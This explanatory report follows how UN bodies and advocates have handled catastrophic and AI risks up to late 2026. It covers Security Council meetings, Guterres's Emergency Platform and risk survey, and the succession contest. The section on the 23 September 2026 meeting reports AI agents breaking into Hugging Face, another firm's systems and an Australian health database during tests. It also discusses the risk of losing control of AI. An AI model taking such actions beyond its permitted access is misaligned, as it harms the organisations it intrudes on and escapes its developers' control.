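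The resolution shows that a threat to the peace need not involve an aggressor. Members agreed easily because it did not require any permanent member to accept blame or a new obligation. The Council did much less about COVID-19, although it was far worse. The United States and China argued over whether a text should mention the WHO, and members did not adopt their first resolution on the pandemic until 1 July 2020, five months after the WHO had declared an emergency. That resolution called for ceasefires in armed conflicts.

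### The climate veto of 2021

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a draft resolution on climate change and security. It would have made climate a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict and asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years. It set no limits on emissions. Niger held the Council presidency, and 113 countries co-sponsored the text. On 13 December twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained.

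Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India said that climate policy belonged in the climate convention, where every country has a voice. It had made much the same complaint about resolution 1540. But many developing countries had co-sponsored the draft, so India did not speak for all the states without Council seats.

The sponsors failed to win a general mandate, but the Council had mentioned climate in resolutions on particular places since 2017, starting with the Lake Chad region. Members that oppose treating climate as a separate subject have been more willing to accept it as one cause of a conflict already on the agenda.

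A permanent member has even more reason to object when a resolution concerns its own weapons. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a US-Japanese draft resolution that reaffirmed the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, while the United States was accusing Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit.

### Meetings on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

Every formal Council meeting devoted to AI up to September 2026 began with a member that held the presidency:

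| Date | Convened by | Format | Briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | Guterres; Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
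| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the first meeting. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against its use for censorship and repression. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place for the discussion. In December 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second meeting, which Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* describes as covering both the opportunities and the risks of AI.

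Members also met informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting in December 2023 on AI and disinformation, and Greece, France and South Korea held another in April 2025. At the second meeting, one member noted that some Council committees already review new technologies periodically and suggested that the whole Council could do the same. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by the independent organisation Security Council Report. In August 2025, its list of Council documents on AI had only three entries: two meeting records and a presidential statement of October 2024, drafted by Switzerland, in which the Council promised more systematic attention to scientific advances in general.

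Speakers gave catastrophe more attention in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio told members that some AI systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, and might then operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked for research into how to verify agreements, since rival countries would not take each other's word. Guterres asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

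The American position had changed with the administration. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Nordic countries wanted the Council to stay engaged and support regulation efforts, according to the Permanent Mission of Iceland to the UN's *Joint Nordic Statement* (2025). According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published before the meeting, members agreed that misuse of AI could threaten peace but differed over the Council's role. Some wanted it to anticipate threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular did not want the Council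 to pre-empt talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

The Council came closest to a common position on AI on 31 December 2025, when Slovenia, about to leave the Council, issued a joint statement with France, Denmark and Greece. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement recognised both AI's potential and the serious risks of irresponsible use. Only four of the 15 members signed, but France and Greece would both hold the presidency in autumn 2026.

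### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened the 2026 meeting because of that summer's accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions over five days by Hugging Face's count. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot later explained the decision in a *Le Grand Continent* essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He wrote that models acting outside the limits their designers had set were a real threat, and that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident.

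The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, on 23 September. A French diplomatic source had revealed the plan only nine days earlier, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). The AI Panel's brief came out a week after that, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

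Barrot chaired the meeting, and Bengio spoke first, about the agents' behaviour that summer. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said, as quoted in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). He acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going. He told the Council that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and added, "They can." He called for licensing of frontier AI.

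Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. The dangers he named were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

Altman, who attended in person, said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align and monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast way to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. He said decisions of this weight "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

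Amodei joined by video and said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

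Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, disagreed with the others on emphasis. He thought the greatest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He criticised science-fiction imagery and language that makes AI sound human, and suggested companies should have to share complete logs of what their agents did. He also recommended open-source AI, which Hugging Face's business depends on.

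For all their differences, each of the four wanted better reporting or disclosure of incidents. A reporting duty would be cheap compared with a limit on training, and the Council could in principle impose one through national laws, as it did with controls on weapons materials. The permanent members' replies made that look remote. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, summarise what all five said:

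- France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global system of governance.
- Britain said governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and must prepare for accidents.
- China called for cooperation and equal weight for development and security.
- Russia said human control of AI came first, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself.
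- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause.

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasted this with China's support for shared governance. But the two governments had made a narrow deal on AI incidents, which suggests that the United States objects less to exchanging warnings than to exchanging them through the UN.

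France also had to show that the subject belonged in the Council. It argued that AI spreads expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. Resolution 1540 is a precedent for the argument about misuse. It already obliges every state to outlaw private attempts to make biological weapons, whatever tools people use, but it does not oblige governments to check whether an AI model could help with such attempts. Loss of control is harder to fit into the Council's past practice because there may be no hostile group to outlaw, which makes it closer to Ebola.

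None of these accounts mentions a resolution or a presidential statement. Barrot called the meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible. The meeting was new in that the heads of leading AI companies came to answer ambassadors' concerns about accidents at their own firms. Whether it was a first step depends on later Council presidents, who don't have to follow France's lead.

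### The autumn debates

The next two presidents kept technology on the programme, but with a different emphasis. On 29 October Greece held an open debate on emerging technologies and maritime security, at which Latvia spoke (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*, 2026). On 24 November Latvia's president chaired another on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change (Chancery of the President of Latvia, *TIEŠRAIDE*, 2026).

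In the November debate, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council it had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace. But he pointed governments to the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue for the work itself. He also repeated his call to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Fourteen months earlier, he had asked the Council to have one finished by 2026. By early December there was no sign of a Council decision on frontier AI.

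### "Aware but Unwired"

New York University's Center on International Cooperation examined why so much discussion has led to so little in a paper subtitled *Aware but Unwired*. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* argues that governments designed the Council for threats from identifiable actors whose conduct others could trace. AI brings in private companies and opaque systems, and makes it harder to establish who did what. The paper identifies five gaps:

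- The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI risks.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- Existing mechanisms struggle to establish responsibility for harm involving AI.
- Members have not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

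The paper recommends against seeking a new subsidiary body or agenda item, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create one. It proposes recurring briefings on AI, routine attention to AI in country discussions, more use of the Council's expert groups to monitor violations, and clarification of Article 39. Permanent members developing military AI are likely to resist regulation, according to the paper. Using AI to help peacekeepers and mediators would meet less opposition, and an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 covered such uses.

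That is a sensible order for a divided Council, but the easiest steps do the least to reduce catastrophic risk. Better early warning of a civil war would not help contain an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. Recurring briefings are the most useful of the easy proposals, because each Council president could invite the co-chairs of the AI Panel and, for military AI, other experts, without a resolution.

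The Center also argues that debates matter even when they produce no decisions. When states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control", they may gradually create customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. This could happen for weapons, where many governments already use the phrase, but is less likely for civilian frontier AI. The United States, where the companies Bengio warned about are based, uses the same debates to record its objections, and Russia accepts human control only if each state sets its own terms.

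Under Article 39, the Council could do something no other UN body can: declare a severe loss of control over an AI system a threat to the peace. A resolution modelled on the one it adopted on Ebola could do this and urge governments to report incidents, without ordering them to. The United States would have to vote for it or abstain, which seems unlikely after Kratsios's two speeches unless something worse happens than the break-in at Hugging Face. Even a much worse event might not be enough. In 2020, while a pandemic was killing people in every region, the United States and China spent months arguing over whether a resolution should mention the WHO.

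## The Secretary-General's plans for managing all global risks together

The Secretary-General has no vote in the Security Council and cannot order governments to act, but he can warn of a danger without anyone's permission. In 2021 António Guterres used that freedom to propose that the UN prepare for every kind of global catastrophe together. In 2024 governments accepted some of his wording but few of the mechanisms he proposed. His staff have since carried out parts of the plan that did not require a vote. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor.

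### What a Secretary-General can do alone

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace, but he cannot make governments act on it. Guterres invoked the article over Gaza in December 2023. The Council met within two days, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution that followed.

The Secretary-General can also appoint advisers, commission reports, convene governments and agencies, and move staff between tasks within the approved budget. In 2022 Guterres formed a Global Crisis Response Group, without waiting for a resolution, to deal with the jump in food, fuel and borrowing costs after Russia invaded Ukraine. He appointed his advisory body on AI in the same way a year later.

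Member states must agree before the UN can open a new office funded by dues or put any duty on a government. Changing the Charter is harder, because two-thirds of the members must adopt and ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 2021, Guterres proposed a small unit to study the future and a full UN office to replace his youth envoy's post. He could form the unit from existing UN staff without member states' approval, but the youth office required a General Assembly resolution.

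### *Our Common Agenda*

In a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, governments asked the Secretary-General to recommend ways of dealing with present and future challenges. Guterres responded with *Our Common Agenda*, which the UN published in September 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day.

Most of the report is about development, climate, human rights and finance, with about two pages on extreme risks. Guterres wrote that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction, and that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals had since added other ways for a catastrophe to happen. He wanted such risks to be better defined but did not want governments to wait for better definitions before acting.

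The Secretary-General's central idea was that preparations should be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", since nobody could know what the next disaster would be. It might be a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a technology that had escaped control. Rhodes and Kemp had reached a similar view about risks not yet identified. The UN's specialised bodies each prepare for their own hazard, so a plan that covered all hazards would fill a gap.

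Guterres proposed that the UN give governments a report on global risks every five years and set up an Emergency Platform, a procedure for bringing leaders together in a large crisis of any kind. *Our Common Agenda* also dealt with the longer term. Guterres thought young people and future generations were "barely represented" in global decisions, according to IISD's *Secretary-General Unveils Vision for Future-Oriented UN*. He proposed a special envoy for future generations and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that had supervised territories on their way to independence and suspended its work in 1994. A Futures Lab would work with governments, universities and companies and report regularly on long-term trends and catastrophic risks, according to a page the United Nations (2021) published with *Our Common Agenda*.

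### From the proposals to the Pact for the Future

Guterres asked a High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism to develop his ideas. Its co-chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. In its 2023 report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, the board recommended six broad "shifts" in how countries cooperate, including one towards anticipating dangers that cross borders, such as AI and biological risks. The board could only advise, and governments did not have to respond.

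Guterres wanted governments to make their decisions at a Summit of the Future in September 2023. They postponed it by a year, partly because many developing countries feared that it would distract from the UN's development goals. Germany and Namibia led the negotiations, which began in January 2024 with a first draft that went through five revisions.

The Pact for the Future nearly failed on the day of the summit. Russia proposed an amendment barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", according to Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024). Six countries, including Iran, North Korea and Venezuela, co-sponsored it. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, opposed the amendment with support from Mexico and Cameroon, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The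 Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, to take no action on the amendment. It then adopted the Pact by consensus, along with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations.

| Proposal | What Guterres wanted in 2021 | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Platform | A procedure that would start automatically in any crisis of sufficient scale | Action 54 of the Pact asks him to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response |
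| Futures Lab | A unit to study long-term trends and catastrophic risks | UN staff set it up as a network; the Pact encourages the UN to improve its foresight |
| Global Risk Report | A report to governments every five years | One edition so far, with a promise of a second by December 2026 |
| Special envoy for future generations | A senior official to speak for people not yet born | The Declaration notes the proposal but does not ask him to appoint anyone |
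| Trusteeship Council | A forum where governments would consider the interests of future generations | No agreement |
| Existential risk | An effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks | The Pact's opening mentions "rising catastrophic and existential risks"; no process for defining them |

The proposals that fared best were those Guterres could carry out with his own staff. The proposal to use the Trusteeship Council on behalf of future generations was probably the least realistic from the start. The Charter fixes that council's membership and functions, and governments that have argued for decades over reforming the Security Council were unlikely to amend the Charter for this purpose.

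The sentence on existential risk was new for an agreement of this kind. Diplomats drafting resolutions can now quote language that the whole membership accepted, which helps in negotiations where delegates prefer wording they have agreed to before. But the sentence is in the introduction and assigns no tasks. The 56 actions that follow mostly cover the dangers separately, under headings such as disarmament, climate and technology.

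The Declaration on Future Generations describes future generations as everyone who does not yet exist and will inherit the planet. Like the Pact, it is non-binding, and most of its commitments are general ones about long-term thinking. But governments agreed to hold a high-level meeting to review their progress in the session that begins in September 2028, and scheduling a review is one way to keep a subject on the Assembly's agenda.

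### Why the Emergency Platform shrank

Guterres never proposed a new organisation with staff waiting for a disaster. A United Nations policy brief that set out the details in 2023 described the platform as a set of protocols. By then the automatic trigger had gone, and the decision to start belonged to the Secretary-General. The procedure would have worked roughly as follows:

1. UN staff assess how severe the crisis is, how far it reaches, how many sectors it affects and whether existing arrangements can cope.
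2. The Secretary-General consults the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the governments and regional organisations concerned, and the relevant agencies.
3. If he decides to go ahead, he assembles a team of technical experts.
4. Governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and civil society groups agree who will do what, and the UN makes their pledges public.

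The Secretary-General based his plans on the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and the food shortages that followed the invasion of Ukraine, according to *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024). All three spread quickly between countries and did most harm to the people with the least protection, but they fell well short of a global catastrophe.

Guterres deliberately set no numerical threshold. He argued that figures could mislead, since two crises with the same death toll may need very different responses. Some critics wanted fixed measures to keep politics out of decisions about which disasters counted. The asteroid warning network uses such measures, but nobody has an equivalent number for a cyberattack spreading into hospitals and banks.

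Most governments liked the general idea, Hoffman reports, and countries in western and northern Europe were the most vocal supporters. The strongest critics were China and members of the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, though none seems to have rejected the platform entirely. They had several worries:

- A crisis might count as "global" only once it hurt rich countries. Debt and inflation had done great damage in poorer ones without prompting anything similar.
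- The Secretary-General might use the platform to interfere in a country's internal affairs.
- Language about involving "stakeholders" could favour companies and organisations with ties to richer countries.
- Those who caused a shock, for example through their carbon emissions, should pay more towards dealing with it.

Past events, including the unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines, support the first worry. The fear of interference is harder to justify on the text alone, because the platform could convene people but had no power to send them into a country. Even so, governments that had seen powerful states justify intervention on humanitarian grounds were unlikely to sign without guarantees.

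Other critics thought the platform unnecessary because the Secretary-General could already call people together, and they feared that a formal procedure would slow him down. The crisis group of 2022 supports their argument, but he had to form it after the crisis had started. Guterres's original plan included regular exercises, contact points and extra staff on call, which would have let the UN practise beforehand. However, the plan came with no new money, so it is unclear how much of this the UN could have paid for.

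Hoffman traces how the drafts changed. In the May 2024 version, governments asked the Secretary-General to "convene and operationalize emergency platforms". The lower case and the plural made clear that each would be temporary. By July they asked him only to write protocols in consultation with them, and had added references to national consent and the Security Council's role.

The final text of Action 54 drops the word "platform". In it, governments asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN system's response, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states, without duplicating the work of other bodies. They kept a definition of a "complex global shock" as an event that severely disrupts a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population, with effects across several sectors, and added that an armed conflict does not by itself qualify.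 They also promised to uphold the Secretary-General's role in bringing governments together during a crisis.

The Secretary-General can therefore legally do about as much as before, but not as quickly. After a very large volcanic eruption, for example, the most useful thing a platform could do in the first weeks would be to convene the main grain exporters before they closed their borders. A Secretary-General could still try, but governments would not have agreed beforehand to come, and each could spend the first days disputing whether the UN should be involved. Even the full platform would have only responded to disasters, without helping to prevent them, and it would have had no permanent staff watching for the next one. This is one argument for new bodies such as the proposed Office of Strategic Threats.

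### The first Global Risk Report

The United Nations (2024) ran an online survey between February and May 2024 for its first *Global Risk Report*. The report cites the proposal in *Our Common Agenda* as its basis, rather than an instruction from member states. The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from people in 136 countries. Most of the rest were too incomplete to use.

The largest group of respondents was 436 risk experts and academics, followed by 387 people from civil society organisations. Another 106 were from companies, 86 were from the UN and 83 were government representatives. Of all respondents, 46% were from Europe and North America and 2% were from Oceania.

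The survey covered 28 risks, which officials and researchers had chosen from more than 100 after reading over 40 other risk reports and consulting UN agencies. They defined a global risk as an event or condition that would do significant harm to a large part of humanity and the planet. This definition covers much more than catastrophic risks, and the list includes debt crises and economic stagnation.

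Respondents rated how likely each risk was to do such harm by 2050 and how severe the effects would be, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The importance score combines these two ratings. Respondents also rated how well international institutions could identify each risk, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. The preparedness score is the average of those three ratings, also out of 7.

| Risk | Rank by importance (of 28) | Importance score | Preparedness score |
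|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| Biorisks (disease outbreaks of any origin) | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

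Four of the six highest-ranked risks were environmental, and inaction on climate change ranked first in three of the seven regions. Respondents thought international institutions were least ready for space-based events, cybersecurity breakdowns, the spread of armed and criminal groups, misinformation, and the failure of states. Overall, they rated the institutions better at spotting risks than at reducing them. The obstacles they named most often were weak governance and a lack of political consensus.

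The survey report then lists 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that scored high on importance and low on preparedness. They include AI, pandemics, biorisks and misinformation. War and weapons of mass destruction are missing, although the scores hardly justify leaving them out. Respondents rated large-scale war as more important than biorisks, and its preparedness score was the same to one decimal place. Weapons of mass destruction and AI differed by a tenth of a point on both measures, but only AI made the list. Someone who reads only the summary could conclude that the UN is reasonably well prepared for nuclear war, which is not what respondents thought.

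Many of the rankings mean little because the risks from 10th to 20th place are within 2.2 points of each other. For the questions on preparedness, each person saw only five randomly chosen risks, so at most about 200 people rated each one.

The scoring is also poorly suited to catastrophes. The report does not give the formula for importance, but the scores look like likelihood multiplied by severity, with a maximum of 49. If so, a near-certain problem with fairly serious effects (7 × 5 = 35) scores far higher than an unlikely one with the worst possible effects (2 × 7 = 14). The severity scale stops at "extremely severe impact", so respondents could not distinguish a disaster that killed a million people from one that ended humanity. Existential risks will nearly always score low in such a survey, even if the respondents' judgement is good.

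Perceptions can also be out of date. Space-based events include solar storms and satellite disruption as well as asteroids, and the UN may well be unready for some of them. But the UN-backed asteroid network already had agreed thresholds for warning every government, and it used them successfully less than a year after the survey closed. Climate change got the highest preparedness score, although current policies would miss the Paris Agreement's temperature goals.

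The survey report responds that perceptions matter because people act on them. That is a fair reason to run the survey, and governments' views would be especially useful to anyone deciding which risk to raise first. But only 83 respondents represented governments, so the headline ranking mainly reflects the opinions of academics and campaigners.

In the same report, Guterres promised to immediately create a team on misinformation and its effects on the UN's own work. He also promised to complete standard procedures by December 2025 for how the UN system anticipates and responds to complex global shocks, in line with Action 54, and to publish a second Global Risk Report by December 2026, his last month in office. It is unconfirmed whether officials finished the procedures on time or whether the second report is ready. The procedures matter more than the report because they are what remains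 of the Emergency Platform. As internal rules, they could set out who leads and who reports to whom among UN agencies, but they could not commit a government to anything.

### Guterres's last warnings

In January 2026 Guterres argued in his yearly speech on priorities that "1945 problem-solving will not solve 2026 problems", as quoted in Global Issues' *UN chief warns of a world in chaos* (2026). He said the world would now pass 1.5°C of warming, at least for a time, and that humanity should steer technology, not the reverse.

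By September, Guterres was putting AI first. Speaking to reporters on 16 September, he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He thought voluntary pauses in AI development would fail if only a few countries observed them.

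Guterres uses the word "existential" loosely in this list. Inequality does enormous harm, but it is hard to see how it would by itself cause extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, which *Our Common Agenda* named first, was not one of the three. There is a political case for the broader usage, because a Secretary-General needs the support of developing countries, but it makes the term less useful for deciding what deserves exceptional measures. Guterres asked for clearer definitions five years ago, and the UN still has none.

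Guterres gave his last address to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day before the Security Council's meeting on AI. He asked the countries leading in AI to share information about safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He also wanted governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a shared framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight, according to Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026). He compared this to how Cold War rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and control escalation.

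The comparison is good, though it does not obviously favour the UN. The United States and the Soviet Union made many of those arrangements directly with each other, including the hotline of 1963 and the main limits on long-range missiles. Two days before the speech, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a similar arrangement with China, under which each would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. This would meet part of Guterres's first request, but the other 191 members of the UN would have no automatic right to the information.

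President Trump took a different position in his own address to the Assembly. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*), although he also said that the United States would monitor the risks. Governments would have to sponsor and negotiate an oversight framework, and the president of the country with the most advanced AI companies had just described the technology as a race. Guterres had a little over three months left in office to persuade governments.

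### An undecided succession

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, so each permanent member can veto a candidate. The current round began with an unusually public process, although the decisive votes are still secret. Candidates had to publish a vision statement and answer questions in webcast sessions, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*.

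The Council held its tenth informal ballot on 30 November and again failed to settle on anyone. Members mark each of the eight candidates "encourage" or "discourage", with red ballots for the permanent members so that a likely veto shows. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gave these results for the leading four:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
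|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

So there is not yet a successor whose statements on catastrophic risk can be compared with Guterres's, and the candidates' careers are only a rough guide to what they would do. Grossi runs the IAEA and knows nuclear inspection better than any previous Secretary-General did. Grynspan, the UN's trade chief, coordinated the task team of the 2022 crisis group, which was the nearest thing in practice to an Emergency Platform. Michelle Bachelet called for a moratorium on dangerous AI systems when she was human rights chief. A photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* shows her taking part in a UN town hall for candidates in July. But the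 permanent members are choosing someone they can all tolerate, and a candidate who promised to press them on AI or nuclear weapons would be harder for them to accept.

The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree on a successor (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*). Some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general, the UN's most senior officials below Guterres, to run the organisation until the Council chose someone. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has said that members may need contingency plans. A caretaker could keep the staff working and might publish the second risk report, but would probably find it harder to summon presidents and prime ministers in an emergency.

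The delay matters most for Guterres's Futures Lab, risk reports and internal procedures for global shocks, because they depend heavily on the Secretary-General's support. A successor under pressure to cut costs could let them lapse without a vote. Governments will still have to review the Pact and the Declaration on Future Generations in the session that begins in September 2028, whoever is Secretary-General.

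## How advocates influence UN bodies

*Our Common Agenda* contained 69 proposals, and organisations worried about catastrophic risk tried to shape several of them. These groups have no vote, so they work through the diplomats who negotiate, the officials who write first drafts and the experts who advise them. The easiest methods, such as answering a consultation, seldom change what governments agree. Assembling a group of governments to sponsor a proposal has the best record, but it can take ten years.

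### Briefings, consultations and seats on panels

Some small countries' permanent missions have fewer than ten diplomats to cover everything the UN discusses. Outsiders can save them work by explaining a risk in two pages and drafting a sentence they can use. Universities, think tanks and campaign groups all offer this kind of help, though larger missions have their own specialists and need it less. The main cost is paying someone in New York or Geneva to spend months getting to know delegates. The result may be a phrase in a resolution or a point in a national statement. A delegate who likes the wording may still lack permission from their government to propose it, or may trade it away late in a negotiation. Diplomats also change posts every few years, and advocates then have to start again with their successors.

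Governments accept wording more readily if they have already accepted it elsewhere. Together First's 2019 study of past reforms, *How to save the world* by former UN official Sam Daws, gives the example of drug-resistant infections. The WHO and the international organisations for food and animal health each passed texts on their own part of the problem, and the General Assembly then based a resolution on those texts.

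Consultations are open to almost anyone. Before a negotiation, UN officials or the governments leading it often invite written comments, as they did for the Global Digital Compact. A submission takes a few days to write and can introduce an unknown group to the official who summarises the replies. But that official may have hundreds to read, and the governments that negotiate the text can ignore the summary. Groups improve their chances by coordinating so that staff see the same request in several submissions.

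Outsiders can serve on expert panels and help write the advice that UN bodies receive. Governments, universities and companies nominate candidates, and the work is usually unpaid. Competition for seats can be stiff, as it was for the AI Panel. The results can be substantial: the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue both began as proposals from an earlier group of advisers. But panel members have to compromise with each other, and the panel's mandate limits what they can jointly say. For example, Bengio and Ressa, who now co-chair the AI Panel, both signed a public call for binding limits on AI in September 2025, but the panel's reports are not allowed to recommend such limits.

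### Money, staff and open letters

Governments and foundations can pay for work they want the UN to do, as the Omidyar Network Fund and three governments did for the AI Panel. A small organisation can pay one researcher's salary and place them in a UN institute, where they may see drafts early and learn who decides what. Lending staff to the Secretariat itself is harder. In the 1990s rich countries supplied the peacekeeping department with more than a hundred military officers free of charge. Developing countries objected that this gave the donors too much influence, and in 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice. Work that depends on a donor can end abruptly, and critics may suspect that the donor bought the conclusions.

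Campaigners time public letters to late September, when presidents, prime ministers and journalists are in New York for the UN General Assembly. Collecting signatures takes some weeks, and each signatory risks a little of their reputation. A letter can bring news coverage, and officials sometimes adopt a phrase from it, but no government has to answer it. Letters also compete with each other. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand to stop work on frontier AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt work on AI that improves itself. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on extreme risks. He timed the statement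 to the Assembly but addressed it to national governments, which, unlike the UN, can license companies and prosecute executives.

An advocate who wants a formal decision eventually needs governments to sponsor it. This takes years, conferences, travel, and staff or allies in several capitals, so large coalitions and well-funded organisations use this route most. For example, Aguirre's institute held a forum in New York in September 2026 with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and a group of former leaders called The Elders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November. On 24 November, Guterres was still asking governments to start them. Even a large coalition can stall when the countries that have the weapons are unwilling, and it can lose members after an election or under pressure from an ally.

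### Outside work on *Our Common Agenda*

In July 2022 an organisation that called itself only "SI" wrote a ten-page plan for influencing Guterres's proposals (SI 2022). SI was almost certainly the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva. The plan includes a joint paper on extreme risks with the UN disaster office. When the paper appeared in 2023, its lead author was Maxime Stauffer, one of the institute's founders.

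SI reasoned that new UN institutions and procedures last for decades, so advice would be worth more while officials were designing them than afterward. It judged 15 of the 69 proposals relevant to the long term and concentrated on seven. It also worried that without expert help, the ideas of existential risk and future generations might become "diluted, politicized, stigmatized" or be used for other people's purposes.

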